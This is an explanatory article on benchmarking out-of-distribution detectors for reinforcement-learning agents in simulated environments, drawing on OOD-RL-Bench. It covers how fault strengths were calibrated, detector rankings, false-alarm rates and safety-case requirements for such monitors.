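The strength of a fault strongly affects how good a detector looks. When Mittag and colleagues made the lander's movements 1.15 times as large, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.61 and, with its threshold set to detect 95 percent of anomalies, flagged 70 percent of normal steps. When they made the movements 2.2 times as large, the AUROC rose to 0.93 and PEDM flagged only 17 percent of normal steps. Researchers who choose the fault strength after seeing such results can unintentionally favour their own detector.

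For the November comparison, Mittag and colleagues fixed the fault strengths before running any detector. They ran a trial policy 20 times at each of a range of settings and measured how much each setting changed the recorded data, for example by the average difference between the faulty readings and those of a matching normal run. They then chose five levels that produced about 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent of the largest effect the fault could have in that environment.

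Combinations of fault and environment were excluded if a stronger setting had a smaller effect, if there were too few distinct levels or if the simulation became unstable. In four of the six environments, including all three with running or walking robots, delayed readings were excluded because a longer delay had a smaller effect. For the robots, this may be because their readings repeat with every stride, so a delay of a whole stride changes them less than a delay of half a stride.

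Of the 54 combinations, 39 passed the screening. Only four faults passed in all six environments: noise, readings set to zero, a sudden shift and a stuck actuator. The main ranking uses only these four. Mittag and colleagues originally required at least six such faults, but lowered the minimum after the screening and before testing any detector.

The levels describe how much a fault changes the data, not how much it harms the robot, so noise at level 100 and a stuck actuator at level 100 are not equally serious. The reward losses that Nasvytis and colleagues used come closer to measuring harm.

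### Policies as the unit of replication

A test can provide much less evidence than its number of recorded steps suggests. Twenty flights with 334 steps each after the fault give 6,680 scores, but consecutive steps are similar and the same policy flew every time. The July results came from a single policy, and the detectors might rank differently on flights by another policy that lands more slowly or tilts more.

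Mittag and colleagues trained ten policies in each environment and fitted every detector separately to each policy's runs. They treated each policy as one data point when calculating confidence intervals. If a detector's AUROC varies between policies with a standard deviation of 0.03, the average over ten policies has a standard error of about 0.01. Recording more runs with the same ten policies would barely reduce this error.

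These precautions changed one conclusion. In a trial with one policy and no time matching, giving ACTI the action appeared to raise its AUROC by 0.09. With ten policies and matched times, the gain was 0.01.

### Fifteen detectors in six environments

The six environments were LunarLander, the two-part pendulum Acrobot, the simulated robots HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid, and a simplified version of the game Breakout. Each detector learned from 30 normal runs per policy. The table shows averages over all environments, the four shared faults and all five strengths. The false-positive rate is measured at 95 percent detection, and the time is the median over the environments, in microseconds per transition.

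| Detector | AUROC | False-positive rate | Delay (steps) | Time (µs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11.1 | 1.7 |
| ACTI plus state-action distance | 0.957 | 13.0% | 15.9 | 1.9 |
| ACTI without actions | 0.949 | 15.0% | 17.5 | 1.7 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 22.0% | 12.5 | 222 |
| Forward prediction error | 0.911 | 24.0% | 11.8 | 0.6 |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 20.6% | 46.4 | 18,439 |
| DEXTER+C | 0.900 | 28.5% | 131.8 | 18,439 |
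| Window statistics | 0.898 | 22.1% | 38.9 | 14 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 34.5% | 27.1 | 2.9 |
| State-action distance | 0.862 | 35.0% | 59.9 | 0.3 |
| Autoencoder | 0.861 | 32.9% | 30.7 | 0.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 38.5% | 53.1 | 0.04 |
| Cumulative sum of readings | 0.740 | 50.5% | 182.5 | 2.6 |
| KDE | 0.715 | 60.8% | 47.2 | 38 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.630 | 82.9% | 225.3 | 15 |

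The state-action distance is a Mahalanobis distance for the state and action together. ACTI-Forward, which is ACTI without a reverse model, was a control and is not in the ranking, but its AUROC was about 0.960.

ACTI's lead was largest for weak faults. At the lowest strength, its AUROC was 0.923, against 0.827 for PEDM and 0.780 for DEXTER. At the upper strengths, the detectors that model transitions were within about 0.02 of each other, and DEXTER reached 0.962 at the highest strength. AUROC therefore gives a designer who only needs to detect severe faults little reason to choose one of these detectors over another.

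Even the best false-positive rate, 12.8 percent of normal steps, is too high for a practical alarm. At 20 steps per second, it would produce two or three false alarms every second. If one step in 1,000 were anomalous, fewer than 1 percent of flagged steps would be anomalous. A real monitor would need a much stricter threshold, and would then miss more faults.

The delays are for thresholds that allow false alarms on about 5 percent of normal steps, or slightly fewer for DEXTER+C. At a 5 percent rate, a detector with independent random scores would have an average delay of about 20 steps. The Mahalanobis distance and KDE had longer delays, partly because false alarms tend to cluster and partly because each missed fault counts as a delay of several hundred steps. Some of the very short delays may include false alarms that happened to come soon after the fault began.

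Nearly all the detectors are fast enough for a controller with 50 milliseconds per step. DEXTER is the exception in Breakout, where it took 117 milliseconds per transition, compared with 4 in LunarLander. It also took between 2 and 100 minutes to fit, while ACTI took about 7 seconds and PEDM 44 seconds. Mittag and colleagues measured scoring time on complete recorded runs, which lets some detectors process many steps at once, so scoring one step at a time during operation could be slower.

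#### How much of the lead comes from ACTI's model?

ACTI's lead over PEDM may come more from averaging its scores than from its model of transitions. Averaging over 20 steps raised ACTI's AUROC by 0.040 for faults of medium strength. Its lead over PEDM, whose score uses only the latest transition, was 0.041.

Forward prediction error and ACTI-Forward both use a single network that predicts the next state. ACTI-Forward also scales the errors by their normal covariance, corrects them for the time step and averages them, and its AUROC is about 0.05 higher. Applying the same correction and averaging to PEDM would show whether its ensemble is worth the extra computation.

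### Gaussian and kernel densities compared

The KDE beat the Mahalanobis distance in LunarLander, both on the four shared faults and on all nine faults in July, but it did much worse over all six environments. The table shows their AUROCs in each environment.

| Environment | Numbers per state | KDE | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 6 | 0.696 | 0.645 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 0.816 | 0.753 |
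| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.769 | 0.890 |
| Ant | 27 | 0.652 | 0.916 |
| Humanoid | 45 | 0.666 | 0.959 |
| Breakout | 128 | 0.693 | 0.797 |

The KDE won in the two environments with the fewest variables per state and lost in the other four. It can fit the lander's non-Gaussian data when there are few variables, but with many, most new states are far from every training point, whether they are normal or faulty. Mittag and colleagues also kept only a sample of the training points to limit computation, which leaves the remaining points even further apart.

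Extra readings can even help a Gaussian, because small deviations add up. Suppose the readings are independent and noise increases the variance of each by 25 percent. The Mahalanobis distance then has an AUROC of 0.62 with 8 readings and 0.77 with 45.

The distribution of the data probably matters too. For Breakout, Mittag and colleagues reduced 1,600 black-or-white pixel values to 128 numbers, each a random weighted sum of the pixels. Sums of many values tend to be roughly Gaussian, which favours the Mahalanobis distance. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the number of readings, because the six environments also differ in many other ways.

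None of the fifteen detectors was a normalizing flow, a flow-matching model or a diffusion model, so the ranking doesn't show whether such a model would beat ACTI or even a single Gaussian. A flow over states or transitions would be a sensible addition to the benchmark, because plain likelihood from a simple flow did well on most tabular datasets.

### Faults that remain hard

In July, the best detectors had AUROCs of at least 0.998 for noise, readings set to zero and shuffled readings. Delayed readings and movements enlarged only after a main-engine command were much harder to detect. PEDM did best on both, with AUROCs of 0.697 and 0.636 respectively. When set to catch 95 percent of anomalous steps, it also flagged 85 and 88 percent of normal steps, only slightly fewer than the 95 percent that guessing would flag.

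The action-dependent fault is hard to detect partly because the benchmark labels every step after it begins as anomalous, even when the craft fires another engine and the fault has no direct effect. A detector that recognized the fault perfectly on 27 percent of the steps and guessed on the rest would have an AUROC of about 0.636. PEDM may therefore have detected the fault well when it was active. A better test would also report results for only the steps where the fault is active.

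Averaging over time can spread evidence from active steps to inactive ones. This may be one reason ACTI did well on a similar fault in Breakout, where its AUROC was 0.894, compared with 0.600 for PEDM. In Acrobot, however, no detector exceeded 0.645.

Delayed readings passed the screening only in LunarLander and Breakout. PEDM scored highest in LunarLander (0.733), and DEXTER+C scored highest in Breakout (0.720). Mittag and colleagues draw no conclusions about delays in the other four environments.

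No detector was best for every fault. In July, the KDE led on the sudden shift and the stuck engine, window statistics led on three sensor faults, and PEDM led on the other four. The detector with the highest AUROC was not always the fastest to raise an alarm. When movements were always enlarged, PEDM had a higher AUROC than window statistics (0.927 versus 0.899) but took 297 steps to raise an alarm, while window statistics took 27, partly because of a looser threshold.

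### Limits of the ranking

Mittag and colleagues built both the benchmark and ACTI, the detector that ranked first on it. To avoid favouring ACTI, they fixed the fault strengths in advance and named three main comparisons before seeing any results. They also reported that their original idea, the reverse model, brought no benefit. But they chose the faults, the environments and the settings of the competing detectors. Within each environment, all runs had the same maximum length, which suits ACTI's correction for the time step. A test by another group, on tasks with less regular schedules, would be stronger evidence.

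The main ranking covers a narrow set of faults. Three of its four fault types alter recorded readings after the run has finished, so the policy never reacts to them. Such faults may be easier to detect on a real robot, where they affect its behaviour. All faults begin abruptly or follow a fixed schedule, and only one occurs at a time, whereas real hardware can develop several at once.

Testing detectors repeatedly on the same public faults can also lead researchers to design detectors for those faults. Mittag and colleagues think the best defence is to test on families of faults that the designers have not seen.

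The benchmark also includes no attackers. Someone who knows the detector could search for changes that mislead the policy but keep the anomaly score low. Nasvytis and colleagues warn that an attacker could spread small, correlated changes over many steps to evade detectors that check one transition at a time. A high AUROC on random sensor noise is no evidence that a detector would catch such an attack.

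### What safety assurance requires

To decide whether a system is safe enough for a particular use, safety engineers set out their reasons in a safety case, a documented argument backed by evidence. According to Hodge and colleagues, the engineers derive requirements for each learned component from the ways it could contribute to a hazard. Independent testers check these requirements before the system enters service, and monitoring afterwards has to confirm that the assumptions still hold.

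Hodge and colleagues recommend measurable requirements for detectors, such as a maximum false-positive rate at a given true-positive rate, instead of a general demand for robustness. The false-positive rate at a 95 percent true-positive rate fits this recommendation, but the 95 percent refers to faults in the benchmark. A detector that finds 95 percent of simulated faults may find far fewer of those that occur in service.

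A detection requirement must also account for the time available to respond. If a delivery robot must raise an alarm within 10 steps to stop before it hits someone, engineers need to know how often it does so. ACTI's average delay of 11.1 steps does not show this, because many quick alarms and a few very late ones could give the same average.

To predict how many alarms will be real, engineers also need to know how often anomalies will occur. Hodge and colleagues describe it as an open challenge to estimate how often, and how far, a system will depart from the conditions it was designed for. Simulated benchmarks cannot supply the anomaly rate, because researchers decide how many runs contain a fault. The rate has to come from operating records, which may take years to collect for rare faults.

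Slow changes are another gap in testing. Hodge and colleagues want monitors to detect both sudden events, such as a lighting failure in a warehouse, and gradual ones, such as plants growing around an agricultural robot. The slowest fault in OOD-RL-Bench reaches full strength after 200 steps, or 400 for Breakout in the November version, which is 10 or 20 seconds at 20 steps per second.

The review also cautions against treating good detection figures as proof of safety. A system that fails 1 percent of the time can still cause serious accidents, so Hodge and colleagues recommend redundant monitors. They add that some researchers wrongly equate "out-of-distribution" with "unsafe". A system can also fail in a familiar situation if its policy learned the wrong response. To measure a monitor's benefit, engineers would have to test the whole system, including its response to alarms, and count the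 accidents the monitor prevents and the hazards its false alarms create.

Hodge and colleagues note that most standard test sets and baseline methods are for images, and that results depend heavily on which anomalies the testers choose. OOD-RL-Bench extends such testing to sequences of states and actions, and its detectors need only a recorded run. A manufacturer could therefore add logs from its own robot that contain faults from its hazard analysis, and test detectors on the failures that matter for its safety case.
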